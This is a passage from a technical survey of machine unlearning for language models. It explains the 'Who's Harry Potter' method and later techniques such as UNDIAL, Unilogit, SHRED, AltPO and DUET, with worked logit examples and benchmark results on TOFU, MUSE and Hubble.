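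The ideal training target at each position is the token that a model not trained on the books would have predicted, which Eldan and Russinovich call the generic prediction. Only a Llama 2 retrained without the books could supply it exactly, so they approximate it in two ways and combine the two.

### The reinforced model

The first approximation starts by training the model further on the material it should forget. The forget set held 2.1 million tokens from the books and 1 million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. After three epochs, this "reinforced model" tended to produce Harry Potter content even when the prompt didn't refer to the books, such as continuing "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione.

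Tokens whose logits rose during this extra training probably belong to the books. The method lowers them:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{original}} - \alpha \, \mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{original}})$$

Here each $v$ is a list of logits, one per token, and ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The strength setting α was 5. The token with the highest adjusted logit becomes the training label.

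Take the prompt "Harry Potter went back to class where he saw", with invented logits for four possible next tokens:

| Next token | Original model | Reinforced model | Adjusted, with ReLU | Adjusted, without ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 8 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Hermione | 7.5 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| his | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| a | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 6.5 |

The scores for "Ron" and "Hermione" both fall, which answers the second objection. The label becomes "his". Without ReLU, it would be "a", only because the extra training happened to make that word less likely.

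However, ReLU makes the formula's result depend on shifts in the reinforced model's logits that have no effect on what that model writes. Adding 1 to all of these logits would leave the model's probabilities unchanged, but it would change the adjusted logits of "his" and "a" to 0 and 1.5, and so change the label.

Eldan and Russinovich identified two situations in which this approach fails. In one, the original model ranks "Ron" first and "Hermione" second, but the reinforced model, which has had more training on the books, reverses the order. The formula then lowers "Hermione" and leaves "Ron" on top. In the other, the prompt already names a main character. The original model gives the answer such a high probability that reinforcement hardly changes the logits, so there is almost nothing to subtract.

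### The dictionary of generic terms

The second approximation changes the text instead. Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 random passages from the forget set and asked it to list expressions peculiar to the books, with a generic alternative for each. In one sample, "Harry" became "Jon", "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" became "Skyball". The combined lists formed a dictionary of about 1,500 entries.

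The original model then processes the translated text, and its predictions serve as the generic predictions. After "Harry Potter studies", it tends to predict words like "magic", but after "Jon studies", where Jon is an unknown character, it might predict art or the sciences. Training teaches the model to make these generic predictions on the original text.

The aim is to break the link between Harry Potter and magic, so the input must keep the real name while the label comes from the translated version. If training only renamed Harry inside the model, anyone could still recover the information by typing the new name and translating the answer back.

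This can make names inconsistent. If Harry walks up to someone and says "Hi, my name is Harry", the translated text produces the label "Jon" for the last word. The model would learn that a character called Harry introduces himself as Jon, and Eldan and Russinovich found that it did start to write inconsistent text. To correct this, within each block of 512 tokens, they leave a dictionary term out of the loss from its second appearance onward and lower the logits of replacement names whose originals have already appeared.

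The full algorithm combines the two approximations more closely than the formula above suggests. It compares the reinforced model's logits on the real text with the original model's logits on the translated text:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{translated}} - \alpha \, \mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{translated}})$$

This helps when the prompt already names a character. Suppose "Ron" has a logit of 10 after "Harry Potter's two best friends are" in both the original and the reinforced model. The first formula subtracts nothing because the two logits are equal. If the original model gives "Ron" a logit of only 3 after the translated prompt, the difference is 7, and the adjusted logit is 3 − 5 × 7 = −32.

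### From a sentence in the books to its labels

In one passage that Eldan and Russinovich print, Hermione tells the others to stand still and clutches at Ron. Then comes the line "Just look around," followed by "said Harry". The label for "Harry" comes about as follows:

1. The dictionary translates the whole block, so that in the sample version Ron becomes Tom and Harry becomes Jon.
2. The original model reads the translated block and gives logits for the word after "said". The reinforced model does the same for the real block.
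3. The method subtracts five times the positive differences, and the token with the highest remaining logit is "Jack".
4. In training, the model reads the real text up to "said", including the names Hermione and Ron, and learns to predict "Jack".

The label is "Jack" rather than "Jon" because the dictionary changes only the model's input, while the labels are the model's own predictions. In the same passage, the label for "Ron" is "her", the label for the first token of "Ravenclaw" is "the", and the label for "wands" in "They directed their wands" is "gaze".

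Ordinary words also get labels. For example, the label for "said" is "exclaimed", which the model would have predicted anyway. So at most positions, training pushes the model towards fluent English that it could already write, which should protect phrases like "my name is".

But the method keeps only the highest-scoring token as the label. In the invented example above, the adjusted logits give "his" a probability of about 0.63 and "a" about 0.23, while the label gives "his" a probability of 1. Repeated training on such labels can make a model assign a generic word a higher probability than a retrained model would. The probability of "the" after "Harry Potter studies" rose from 0.09 to 0.57 in 120 steps.

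### Results on Llama-2-7B

Fine-tuning on the labels took one or two GPU-hours, compared with more than 184,000 for Llama 2's original training. To measure forgetting, Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 write 300 prompts from random passages and sort the model's completions by how much they revealed. A detail unique to the books counted five times as much as one typical of them, such as a wizard the prompt didn't call for. A second familiarity score averages the probability of book-specific next tokens on 30 prompts.

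| Training steps | Familiarity, completions | Familiarity, probabilities | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.290 | 0.244 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.663 |
| 20 | 0.040 | 0.062 | 0.431 | 0.569 | 0.676 |
| 40 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.420 | 0.565 | 0.669 |
| 80 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.416 | 0.560 | 0.665 |
| 120 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.414 | 0.557 | 0.657 |

The last three columns show accuracy on tests of answering science questions, choosing plausible continuations and resolving pronouns. The first 20 steps account for almost nine tenths of the fall in completion familiarity but only about a third of the loss on ARC-Challenge. After step 80, completion familiarity stops improving, while all three accuracies keep falling. The number of steps controls the strength of unlearning here too, although the damage is mild throughout compared with the collapse under gradient ascent.

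Forgetting was uneven across prompts. At step 60, the completion score had already fallen to 0.017, but the probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" had dropped only from 0.22 to 0.18. That probability reached zero at step 120.

On a prompt where Harry wants to tell something to "Professor", the original model gave the first token of "Dumbledore" a probability of 0.72 and the first token of "McGonagall" the rest. After 20 steps, "Dumbledore" had fallen to 0.13, but "S" had risen from zero to 0.25 and "Qu" to 0.04. These tokens presumably begin Snape and Quirrell, two other Hogwarts teachers. So the "Ron" to "Hermione" problem appeared here as well, but only briefly. By step 40, "Qu" was back at zero and "S" had dropped to 0.05.

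The finished model described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director" and gave him a talking cat and a dragon as best friends. Some knowledge of the books remained. When asked for famous fictional schools, the model listed Hogwarts but attributed it to a "Harry Hex" series. It also still produced "Mudblood" when given a prompt to complete about the wizards' insult for people of non-magical parentage. Eldan and Russinovich considered such leaks to be knowledge a person could get from Wikipedia without reading the books.

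GPT-4 judged completions inaccurately, so the experimenters inspected the final ones by hand. They also published the model and invited others to break it. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that indirect questions still get the model to produce terms from the books.

The larger gap in the evaluation is the lack of a retrained model. Nobody had a Llama 2 trained without Harry Potter, so it is unclear what familiarity score would have been right. In a second experiment, Eldan and Russinovich added the books to the training data of Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model that had learned only from synthetic text, and then unlearned them. The original Phi-1.5 could have served as a reference, but they published figures only for Llama because the results were similar. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) does have such a reference for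 the same novels. It compares a 1-billion-parameter model trained on web text alone with one trained on web text plus all seven books.

### What each half contributes

Eldan and Russinovich also tried each ingredient alone. They report that with the reinforced model but no dictionary, no setting reduced familiarity "by more than a factor of 0.3". This could mean a fall of at most 30%, to about 0.20, or a fall to 30% of the starting value, about 0.09. Both are far above 0.007, and the reinforced model alone had no effect on prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are".

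The dictionary alone, with α = 0, worked much better. The experimenters could find settings that matched the familiarity score of the full method, but the model then lost more general ability:

| Test | Original model | Full method | Dictionary alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.440 | 0.414 | 0.40 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.744 | 0.724 | 0.70 |
| BoolQ | 0.807 | 0.796 | 0.79 |
| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.54 |
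| OpenBookQA | 0.338 | 0.328 | 0.33 |
| PIQA | 0.767 | 0.760 | 0.75 |
| WinoGrande | 0.663 | 0.657 | 0.61 |

This comparison of methods is fair because it holds forgetting constant and looks only at damage. The evidence that the dictionary is important is strong, but the evidence that the reinforced model reduces damage is weaker. It rests mainly on WinoGrande. The differences on the other tests are two points or less, and there are no repeated runs to show how much such scores vary by chance.

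The ablation also matters for interpreting later comparisons, because several experimenters tested shortened versions of the method under the name "Who's Harry Potter", including the simplified one that Lee and colleagues ran on MUSE. A poor score for half of the method does not show that the full method would fail.

### Limits of the recipe

The novels suit this method unusually well because they are full of invented names that a dictionary can replace. A textbook has far fewer such names, and it teaches many ideas that a list of expressions can't capture. Eldan and Russinovich were unsure whether the method would work on textbooks without changes.

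The method also depended on GPT-4, which already knew the books and could recognise "Felix Felicis" as a term worth replacing. It would not have the same knowledge of a company's private records. Preliminary experiments suggested that a model can pick out distinctive terms in unfamiliar text. "Who's Harry Potter" also proposed counting unusual word sequences, but left a proper study to others.

The method also removes more than the content of the books. A model trained without the novels but with the rest of the web would still know who Harry Potter is, so the answer "a British actor" is over-forgetting compared with that model. This is unsurprising, because about a third of the forget set was synthetic material about the books, some of it written like an encyclopedia. Eldan and Russinovich assumed that fine-tuning on the lost general knowledge would restore it, but such training might also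 bring back some of what the model was supposed to forget.

Llama 2's tendency to make things up about unfamiliar names only partly explains the invented answers. In a blog post on the work, Eldan and Russinovich attribute the answers to this tendency and not to unlearning, but later experiments showed that with a different substitute, the same model outputs that it doesn't know far more often.

### The name change as a causal intervention

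Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran those experiments in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, where they also asked why replacing names should work. They set a narrower task, in which a model must forget one person but keep everything else in the same document. For example, the model should forget that the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Rantzau but still know that Rantzau is in Holstein.

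In their account, the facts of Wattenbach's life are a confounder, a common cause of both the prompt and its continuation. The phrase "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in 1819 in the town of" leads to "Rantzau" because one biography lies behind both. To remove its influence, one averages over all the lives he might have had:

$$p(Y \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_e p(Y \mid X = x, E = e)\, p(E = e)$$

$X$ is the prompt, $Y$ the next token and $E$ the set of facts about the person. The notation $do(X = x)$ means someone fixes the prompt from outside, so it carries no evidence about which life is real.

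A language model supplies only the term for the actual life. Liu and colleagues estimate the others by borrowing the lives of other people, in three steps:

1. Replace Wattenbach's name in the text with another, such as Paul Marston.
2. Tell the model to complete a passage about Paul Marston, and record its next-token probabilities.
3. Move any probability on Marston's name back to Wattenbach's.

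They repeat this with 20 names, average the results and train the model to match the whole averaged distribution at every token. On this reading, Eldan and Russinovich's dictionary is the special case with one name and without the third step, which deals directly with the "my name is Jon" problem. When Liu and colleagues left that step out and replaced the actress Dany Robin with Donald Trump, the model answered a question about her birth name with "Donald Trump's birth name is Donald John Trump".

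The derivation fits the practice only loosely. It averages over the lives of real people, but the 20 names used in practice came from GPT-4 because lesser-known names worked better. The average was therefore mostly over the model's guesses about people it had little information about. The formula also assumes that the person's name comes before the facts, which usually holds on Wikipedia but fails for a sentence such as "Germany is the birth country of Wattenbach".

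Averaging over replacement names flattens the distribution because different names may suggest different birthplaces. No single birthplace stays likely, so "I don't know" can become the most likely answer. When asked about the professions of Benedetto Varchi, a humanist and poet, a model trained with one replacement name per person described him as a Swiss-Italian mathematician, physicist and engineer. A model trained with 20 names responded with an apology that it could not find any information on him.

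In tests on 100 real people with little-visited Wikipedia pages, GPT-4 judged how often each model responded that it had no information. The share was 49% for the older method, 82% for one name with the new prompt and the restored name, and 84% for averaging over all 20 names. Most of the gain came before any averaging, but averaging raised answer quality from 0.63 to 0.86 on a 0-to-1 scale. Liu and colleagues had to rebuild the older method and left out the reinforced model, so these figures are weak evidence about the full recipe.

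Liu and colleagues also compared the 20-name method with instructing the model to behave as if it had never known the person. *I'm Not Familiar with the Name Harry Potter* had found that such prompting can match fine-tuning. With two people to forget, prompting scored 83 for forgetting on ordinary questions, and the 20-name method scored 86. When up to 100 examples of the model answering questions about other people came before the question, prompting fell to 5, while the 20-name method scored 87.

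On TOFU, Liu and colleagues also replaced book titles with ones of similar meaning (*Shale Stories* became *Slate Tales*) so that the model could still infer the subject. On the 10% task, their methods had the best forget quality without using any retain data, while their reimplementation of the older method stayed below 0.05. On the 5% task, NPO had higher forget quality but lower model utility.

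Using one replacement name brought the model closer to the retrained model than using 20 did. The retrained model assigns much higher probability to some answers than to others, including some wrong ones, whereas averaging over names makes right and wrong answers about equally likely. A developer who wants a model to express ignorance should therefore use more names, and one who wants it to resemble a retrained model should use fewer.

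### What later methods kept

*RKLD* (Wang, Zi and colleagues, 2024) applied the reinforced-model formula to TOFU without the dictionary and kept the whole adjusted distribution as a teacher. In the Newton example, if further training raises the logit for "physicist" from 5 to 8, then α = 1 gives adjusted logits of 2, 2 and 1, which produce exactly the retrained model's distribution. On TOFU, however, the teacher forgot poorly and lost utility when used directly as the unlearned model, especially on paraphrased answers. This agrees with the weak result of the reinforced model in the original ablation.

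Training a student model to imitate the teacher worked better. The loss was reverse KL divergence, which penalises the student most for giving a token much more probability than the teacher does. On the 10% task, this was the only method in the comparison to exceed a forget quality of 0.05 without retain data.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply similar arithmetic to the weights in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* They train a model to memorize the forget set more deeply, then move the original model's weights in the opposite direction. They credit the idea to earlier work on "task vectors". On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, forget quality rose from 0.015 at α = 0.5 to 0.063 at α = 4, then fell to 0.032 at α = 8.

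Other methods also train on what an ignorant model would say, but get that text from a different source. In *CiPO* (2026), which deals with models that reason at length before answering, the model to be unlearned writes its own counterfactual answer and reasoning, so the style stays familiar. In *Decouple to Forget*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) split an answer into separate facts, remove the smallest set that reveals the secret, and have the model write a new answer from the rest. This method doesn't need distinctive names, but it takes two calls to an outside language model for every example.

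Replacement tables for Harry Potter are still in use. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) includes one that renames him Alex Ryden, as part of a method for detecting knowledge that a model has suppressed but not lost. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) supports the use of synthetic material about the books, finding that generated textbook-style chapters made a better forget set for this task than excerpts from the novels.

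Russinovich later chose a smaller goal. *Obliviate* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) aims to stop a model from reciting the Harry Potter books while still letting it answer questions about them. At regular intervals in a memorized text, *Obliviate* takes the ten most likely next tokens, deletes the top one and trains the model on the remaining probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. In the Newton example, "musician" would get 0.73 and "chef" 0.27. The method needs neither a dictionary nor a reinforced model. On ten synthetic articles that the models had memorized, the longest word sequence shared with the original fell from more than 360 words to four or five, and scores on four general tests stayed within 1% of their starting values. Replacing "Ron" with "Hermione" is acceptable under this goal because the text still departs from the book.

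## Later choices of substitute: adjusted distributions, plausible answers and refusals

Eldan and Russinovich trained their model to predict one generic token at each position in the Harry Potter novels. In later methods, the substitute for the forgotten text may be the model's own prediction with the forgotten token made less likely, an invented answer to the same question, or a refusal. These methods also differ in whether they train the model on every token in the forget set or only on the words that carry its facts.

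### Marking down the forgotten token

*UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) takes the original model's logits at each position in the forget set and subtracts a constant γ from the logit of the token that actually comes next. Softmax turns the adjusted logits into a target distribution, and training moves the model towards it. Training one model to match another's distribution is called distillation. Here the targets come from the model's own adjusted predictions, so the method needs no assistant model, dictionary or retain set.

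In the Newton example, the original logits are 5 for "physicist", 2 for "musician" and 1 for "chef". Setting γ = 3 lowers the "physicist" logit to 2, which gives target probabilities of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, the same as the retrained model's. With γ = 10, the target probabilities are 0.0007, 0.73 and 0.27.

A fixed target gives training a place to stop. If $q_v$ is the target probability of token $v$ and $p_v$ the model's current one, a step on the cross-entropy loss changes the logits by

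$$z_v \leftarrow z_v - \eta\,(p_v - q_v)$$

The logits stop changing once the two distributions agree, and if a step overshoots, the next one moves back. With γ = 3 and η = 1, the first step lowers the "physicist" logit by 0.51, compared with 0.06 under gradient ascent. The probability of "physicist" is 0.51 after five steps and 0.44 after ten, and further steps only bring it closer to 0.42. The probability of "chef" rises towards its target of 0.16, whereas gradient ascent gave nearly all the probability to "musician".

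Training ends at the right point only if the target distribution is right, and subtracting the same constant is unlikely to suit every token. If the original model had memorized the biography more thoroughly and given "physicist" a logit of 12, subtracting 3 would still leave that word with a probability of 0.999, so the model would learn to keep the fact.

Dong and colleagues tested UNDIAL on GPT-Neo, an open model with 125 million parameters, using passages that GPT-Neo models are known to have memorized. Extraction likelihood measures how many three-token sequences in the model's continuation also appear in the original text's continuation. MAUVE measures how closely generated text resembles human writing, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives average accuracy on six question-answering tests.

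| Method and strength setting | Extraction likelihood | MAUVE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.202 | 0.718 | 0.503 |
| Gradient ascent, 1 | 0.174 | 0.573 | 0.499 |
| Gradient ascent, 3 | 0.092 | 0.119 | 0.489 |
| Gradient ascent, 5 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.404 |
| NPO, 1 | 0.114 | 0.685 | 0.515 |
| NPO, 2 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.421 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 | 0.500 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 | 0.499 |
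| UNDIAL, γ = 30 | 0.013 | 0.437 | 0.498 |

At their mildest settings, NPO and UNDIAL are practically tied. At stronger settings, the quality of NPO's writing collapses, while UNDIAL's declines and then levels off. Raising γ from 10 to 30 changes little because almost no probability is left to remove. In the Newton example, it would lower the probability of "physicist" from 0.0007 to about a trillionth. UNDIAL still does damage, since MAUVE drops by more than a third at γ = 10. Accuracy barely changes, so question-answering tests alone would have made the method look harmless.

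On the News task of MUSE, UNDIAL converged at every learning rate and γ tested. γ values of 2, 4 and 8 left the model similarly far from the retrained model on the forget set, but larger values moved it further away on the retain set. The fixed target prevents collapse but does not remove the trade-off between forgetting and damage.

### Fixing the probability instead of the subtraction

Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, choose the forgotten token's new probability and let the subtraction follow from it. The token gets $1/|V|$, where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and the others keep their proportions. This requires the logit

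$$\tilde{z}_y = \log \frac{\sum_{v \neq y} e^{z_v}}{|V| - 1}$$

For the three-word vocabulary, the new logit for "physicist" is 1.62, and the target probabilities are 0.33, 0.49 and 0.18. The result is the same whether the original logit for "physicist" was 5 or 12, so Unilogit avoids having to choose γ.

The example's small vocabulary makes the method look better than it would in practice. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, Unilogit would set the probability of "physicist" to 0.00003, far below the retrained model's 0.42. Vasilev and colleagues justify the uniform value as representing complete uncertainty about the forgotten token, and note that untrained models give nearly uniform predictions. But a model retrained without one biography has still learned from the rest of its training data.

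Unilogit also recomputes its target from the current model at every step, on the assumption that the model is getting closer to the retrained one. The forgotten token's target probability stays fixed, but those of the other tokens can change. In the Newton example, each step raises the alternatives' logits in proportion to their probabilities, as gradient ascent does, and the next target is computed from the new probabilities. With small steps taken directly on the logits, training ends at about 0.33, 0.60 and 0.06, whereas keeping the first target would give 0.33, 0.49 and 0.18. A KL term on the retain set is needed to preserve the model's other behavior.

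Even so, the moving target did better in practice. On 100 samples from the News forget set, Vasilev and colleagues measured how far each method's targets were from the retrained model's predictions. UNDIAL's targets were no closer than the original model's unedited predictions, while Unilogit's became closer as training went on. They go too far in arguing that targets computed from the original model alone cannot get any closer, since γ = 3 matches the retrained distribution exactly in the Newton example. But it is plausible that no single γ fits a whole collection of news articles.

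Unilogit gave the best trade-off on MUSE News and on RWKU, a benchmark for forgetting famous people. It also did so nearly always on listings from three sellers on eBay, which employs several of the researchers. Forgetting increased smoothly as the researchers raised the learning rate, which controls the method's strength. On RWKU, plain gradient ascent came close to Unilogit as long as it was stopped before the model began to collapse. The methods differed clearly only at high levels of forgetting.

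### Which words to forget

UNDIAL and Unilogit lower the probability of every token in the forget set. In "Isaac Newton was a famous physicist", this includes "was", which a retrained model would predict just as confidently. Dong and colleagues therefore tried a variant of UNDIAL that trains only on nouns and named entities, which a parser can find automatically. On GPT-Neo, this variant preserved more of the model's writing quality for the same amount of forgetting.

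*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* develops this idea into "targeted information forgetting". It sorts the words of each answer into unwanted words, which carry the private or copyrighted content, and general words. One way is to have GPT-4 pick out the unwanted words, such as the city and country in "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait". The other is to hide each word in turn and have DistilBERT, a small language model, predict it. Words it predicts correctly count as general. This method is cheaper but cruder, because DistilBERT can't predict the person's name either, so the name counts as unwanted.

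Restricting unlearning to selected words was not enough to preserve model utility. On the 5% task of TOFU, NPO lowered utility from 0.76 to 0.11, and applying it only to the unwanted words still lowered utility by 74%. The loss on the general words rose even though training did not aim to raise it, because all the words depend on the same weights. These utility scores evidently use a different scale from those in other papers, where the original model scores 0.62.

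The full method makes two changes. It adds ordinary training on the general words of the forget set, and it replaces NPO's loss on the unwanted words with one that acts on their logits:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_i \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $\hat{y}$ stands for the unwanted words in an answer and $z_i$ for the logit of the $i$-th one. NPO can make a token less likely by raising the logits of all the other tokens, which distorts the rest of the distribution. The new loss rewards only a fall in the token's own logit. Lowering every logit by the same amount would also lower the loss without changing any probability, but in the experiments the model did forget. On Llama-2-7B, forget quality exceeded 0.9 on all three TOFU tasks. The model kept more than 85% of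 its utility on the 1% and 5% tasks and 70% on the 10% task.

The results on MUSE, where the experimenters added training on the retain set and used DistilBERT to select the words, are less even:

| Model | News: verbatim | News: knowledge | News: utility | Books: verbatim | Books: knowledge | Books: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | 63.7 | 54.6 | 99.7 | 45.9 | 69.4 |
| Retrained | 19.8 | 31.7 | 55.3 | 13.9 | 30.1 | 69.0 |
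| Targeted forgetting | 29.4 | 54.7 | 43.7 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 42.1 |

On News, the model forgot too little, and its knowledge score stayed much closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's. On Books, the same method forgot too much and lost more than a third of the utility. An extended version of *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* reports even lower scores on Books, including 0.3 for verbatim memorization. Without training on the retain set, the model lost all utility on both tasks, so choosing the words carefully did not remove the need for retained data on forget sets of this size.

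Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, try to do without retained data by combining word selection with a fixed target. They let the model's own probabilities pick the words. Even in a memorized text, a name or a date usually has a lower probability than the grammar around it. If the model gives "was" 0.99 and "physicist" 0.94, the lower number marks the word to forget. SHRED proceeds as follows:

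1. Run the original model over each text in the forget set and record its prediction at every position. Skip the question, or the first few words of a document, where probabilities are low only because the model has little context.
2. Select the positions where the true token had the lowest probability, by default half of them.
3. At those positions, delete the true token from the prediction and rescale the rest, much as *Obliviate* does. A stronger version also deletes the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 90%, so that the model forgets paraphrases too.
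4. At all other positions, keep the original prediction as the target.
5. Train the model on all of these targets together.

The unselected half of each text does the work of a retain set, since it holds the model to its original predictions on ordinary English. SHRED's scores on four forgetting tasks were:

| Task | Forget score: original | Retrained | SHRED | Utility: original | Retrained | SHRED |
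|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE News | 0.584 | 0.208 | 0.202 | 0.552 | 0.550 | 0.389 |
| MUSE Books | 0.594 | 0.289 | 0.237 | 0.669 | 0.745 | 0.519 |
| Hubble, facts about people and things | 1.000 | 0.119 | 0.113 | 0.501 | 0.515 | 0.512 |
| Hubble, literature | 0.197 | 0.169 | 0.176 | 0.501 | 0.515 | 0.505 |

Hubble trained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch with and without the forget set. Its results therefore test the removal of knowledge from a model's original training, which TOFU and MUSE do not. On the Hubble facts, NPO with retained data removed almost none of the knowledge, ending at 0.964.

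SHRED comes close to the retrained model's forget score on all four tasks. Its utility falls by 0.15 or more on MUSE but not at all on Hubble, probably because MUSE measures utility with questions about closely related text, while Hubble uses accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

TOFU's model utility score can hide the same kind of damage. SHRED scored 0.66, above the retrained model's 0.61, even though its knowledge of the fictitious authors it should have kept fell from 0.99 to 0.74. Its scores rose from 0.07 to 0.25 on real authors and from 0.02 to 0.11 on world facts. Model utility is a harmonic mean, which is most sensitive to the lowest values, so these gains raised the total. Hu and colleagues reasonably describe the gains as recovery of knowledge that fine-tuning had displaced, but the drop on fictitious authors is collateral damage to the text most similar to the forget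 set.

The SHRED experiments also varied the share of selected positions. The model forgot little when 10% were selected. Selecting all of them made it forget the most but also lose the most utility, and the best trade-offs were between 50% and 75%. Selecting every position is close to what UNDIAL does, but SHRED deletes the token entirely, so these results don't cover UNDIAL with a mild γ. SHRED cannot remove a whole field of knowledge unless the forget set mentions each fact, because otherwise there is no token to delete.

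### Plausible wrong answers

With question-and-answer data, the substitute can be a complete wrong answer. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) introduce one such method, AltPO, in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They give the original model a question from the forget set with its answer and tell it to write a different answer with the facts changed. They sample five alternatives for each question so that the model does not simply memorize one new answer.

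Training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), the method from which NPO derives, with the alternative as the preferred answer and the forgotten one as the rejected answer. Let $r_f$ be the ratio $r$ from NPO's loss, computed for the forgotten answer, and $r_a$ the same ratio for the alternative. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \frac{r_f}{r_a}\right)\right]$$

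averaged over the alternatives, plus the usual loss on the retain set. Each step lowers the log-probability of the forgotten answer and raises that of the alternative, with weight $2r_f/(r_a + r_f)$. Setting $r_a$ to 1 gives NPO.

This loss depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so it has no fixed target, unlike UNDIAL's. It keeps falling as that ratio grows, even if both answers become less likely, as long as the forgotten answer's probability drops faster. The retain loss and the choice of alternatives therefore have to keep the model stable.

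The experimenters tested AltPO on Llama-2-7B-chat, tuned every method and averaged the results over three runs. Besides the usual scores, they had GPT-4o mini judge whether answers to the forgotten questions were sensible and consistent with the question.

| Method | Forget quality, 5% | Utility, 5% | Sensible answers, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Utility, 10% | Sensible answers, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
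| Retrained model | 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| NPO | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

AltPO barely beats NPO on TOFU's own two scores. Its improvement is in how sensible its answers to forget-set questions are, which TOFU does not measure. The size of this gain is uncertain because one table in the paper gives NPO's score for sensible answers on the 10% task as 0.20 and another gives it as 0.52. AltPO's remaining errors were mostly small changes to people's names.

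Training a model on alternative answers alone can leave the old ones in place. When Mekala and colleagues kept the alternatives but removed the part of the loss that makes the old answer less likely, forget quality on the 10% task fell from 0.74 to about 10⁻¹². Ordinary training on the alternatives gave about 10⁻¹⁵. They liken this ordinary training to Who's Harry Potter, but it used whole invented answers rather than a label for each token, so it is weak evidence against that method.

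Forget quality also varied with the number of alternatives. It was 0.06 with one, 0.10 with two, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten. Alternatives written by the original model may contain the facts they are meant to replace, so the experimenters also generated them with a base Llama 2 that had not been trained on TOFU. This worked about as well, with a forget quality of 0.71.

### Refusals and the collapse on TOFU

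The same preference loss can train a model to refuse by making a stock phrase such as "I don't know" the preferred answer. Ji and colleagues tested this on TOFU with the same Llama model. Utility fell from 0.62 to 0.58 when the model had to forget 1% of the authors, to 0.02 at 5% and to 0 at 10%. Neither of the usual retain terms raised it above 0.03 on the two larger tasks. Gradient ascent, which uses no substitute, kept a utility of 0.37 at 5%, so supplying a substitute does not by itself limit the damage.

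Excessive refusal may explain part of this collapse. At 5%, the model's ROUGE score on the retained authors fell from 98.2 to 0.9, as one would expect if it answered nearly every question with the same phrase. That alone would bring model utility close to zero, even if the model still had the knowledge. But excessive refusal is unlikely to explain all of it. When Ji and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to refuse to continue the Harry Potter books, its average accuracy on six standard tests fell from 66.9% to 48.1%, and its predictions on Wikipedia text became much worse.

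Mekala and colleagues trained the same Llama model towards refusals on the same benchmark and found no collapse, with utility of 0.52 at 1%, 0.61 at 5% and 0.59 at 10%. Hu and colleagues also report a utility of 0.61 after refusal training on TOFU. The settings probably account for much of the difference. Ji and colleagues' figure of 0.02 comes from one learning rate and one retain weight, at the epoch with the best forget quality, whatever its utility. Mekala and colleagues searched over settings and chose by both forget quality and utility.

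Refusals still did somewhat worse than plausible answers in the tuned comparison. Mekala and colleagues suggest that a stock refusal is so unlike the model's normal answers that the weights must change more to produce it. The refusal is also the same for every question, so a model can learn to produce it by refusing questions about authors in general.

### Learning to refuse from a prompt

*DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) obtains refusals from a prompt instead of writing them. A model instructed to answer as if it had never known Harry Potter mostly complies, and still answers other questions. DUET uses this prompted model as the teacher and trains the same model, without the prompt, to copy it. For each question, the student learns to match the teacher's logits for the first token of the answer, on the 1,000 tokens that the teacher scores highest. The training set has 100 questions about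 the books and 100 about other things, and the teacher receives the same instruction with all of them.

The targets are again fixed numbers that differ from question to question. After training, words like "None" and "Unfortunately" replace Harry Potter names among the most likely first tokens. In the results for Llama-3.2-3B below, the first two columns give the overlap with correct answers on 500 questions about the books and on 100 unrelated ones.

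| Model | Harry Potter questions | Unrelated questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Original with the instruction | 4.5 | 80.1 | 61.5 |
| Ordinary training on refusals | 37.8 | 75.3 | 60.5 |
| NPO with a KL retain term | 33.6 | 80.3 | 59.5 |
| DUET | 6.0 | 78.3 | 61.5 |

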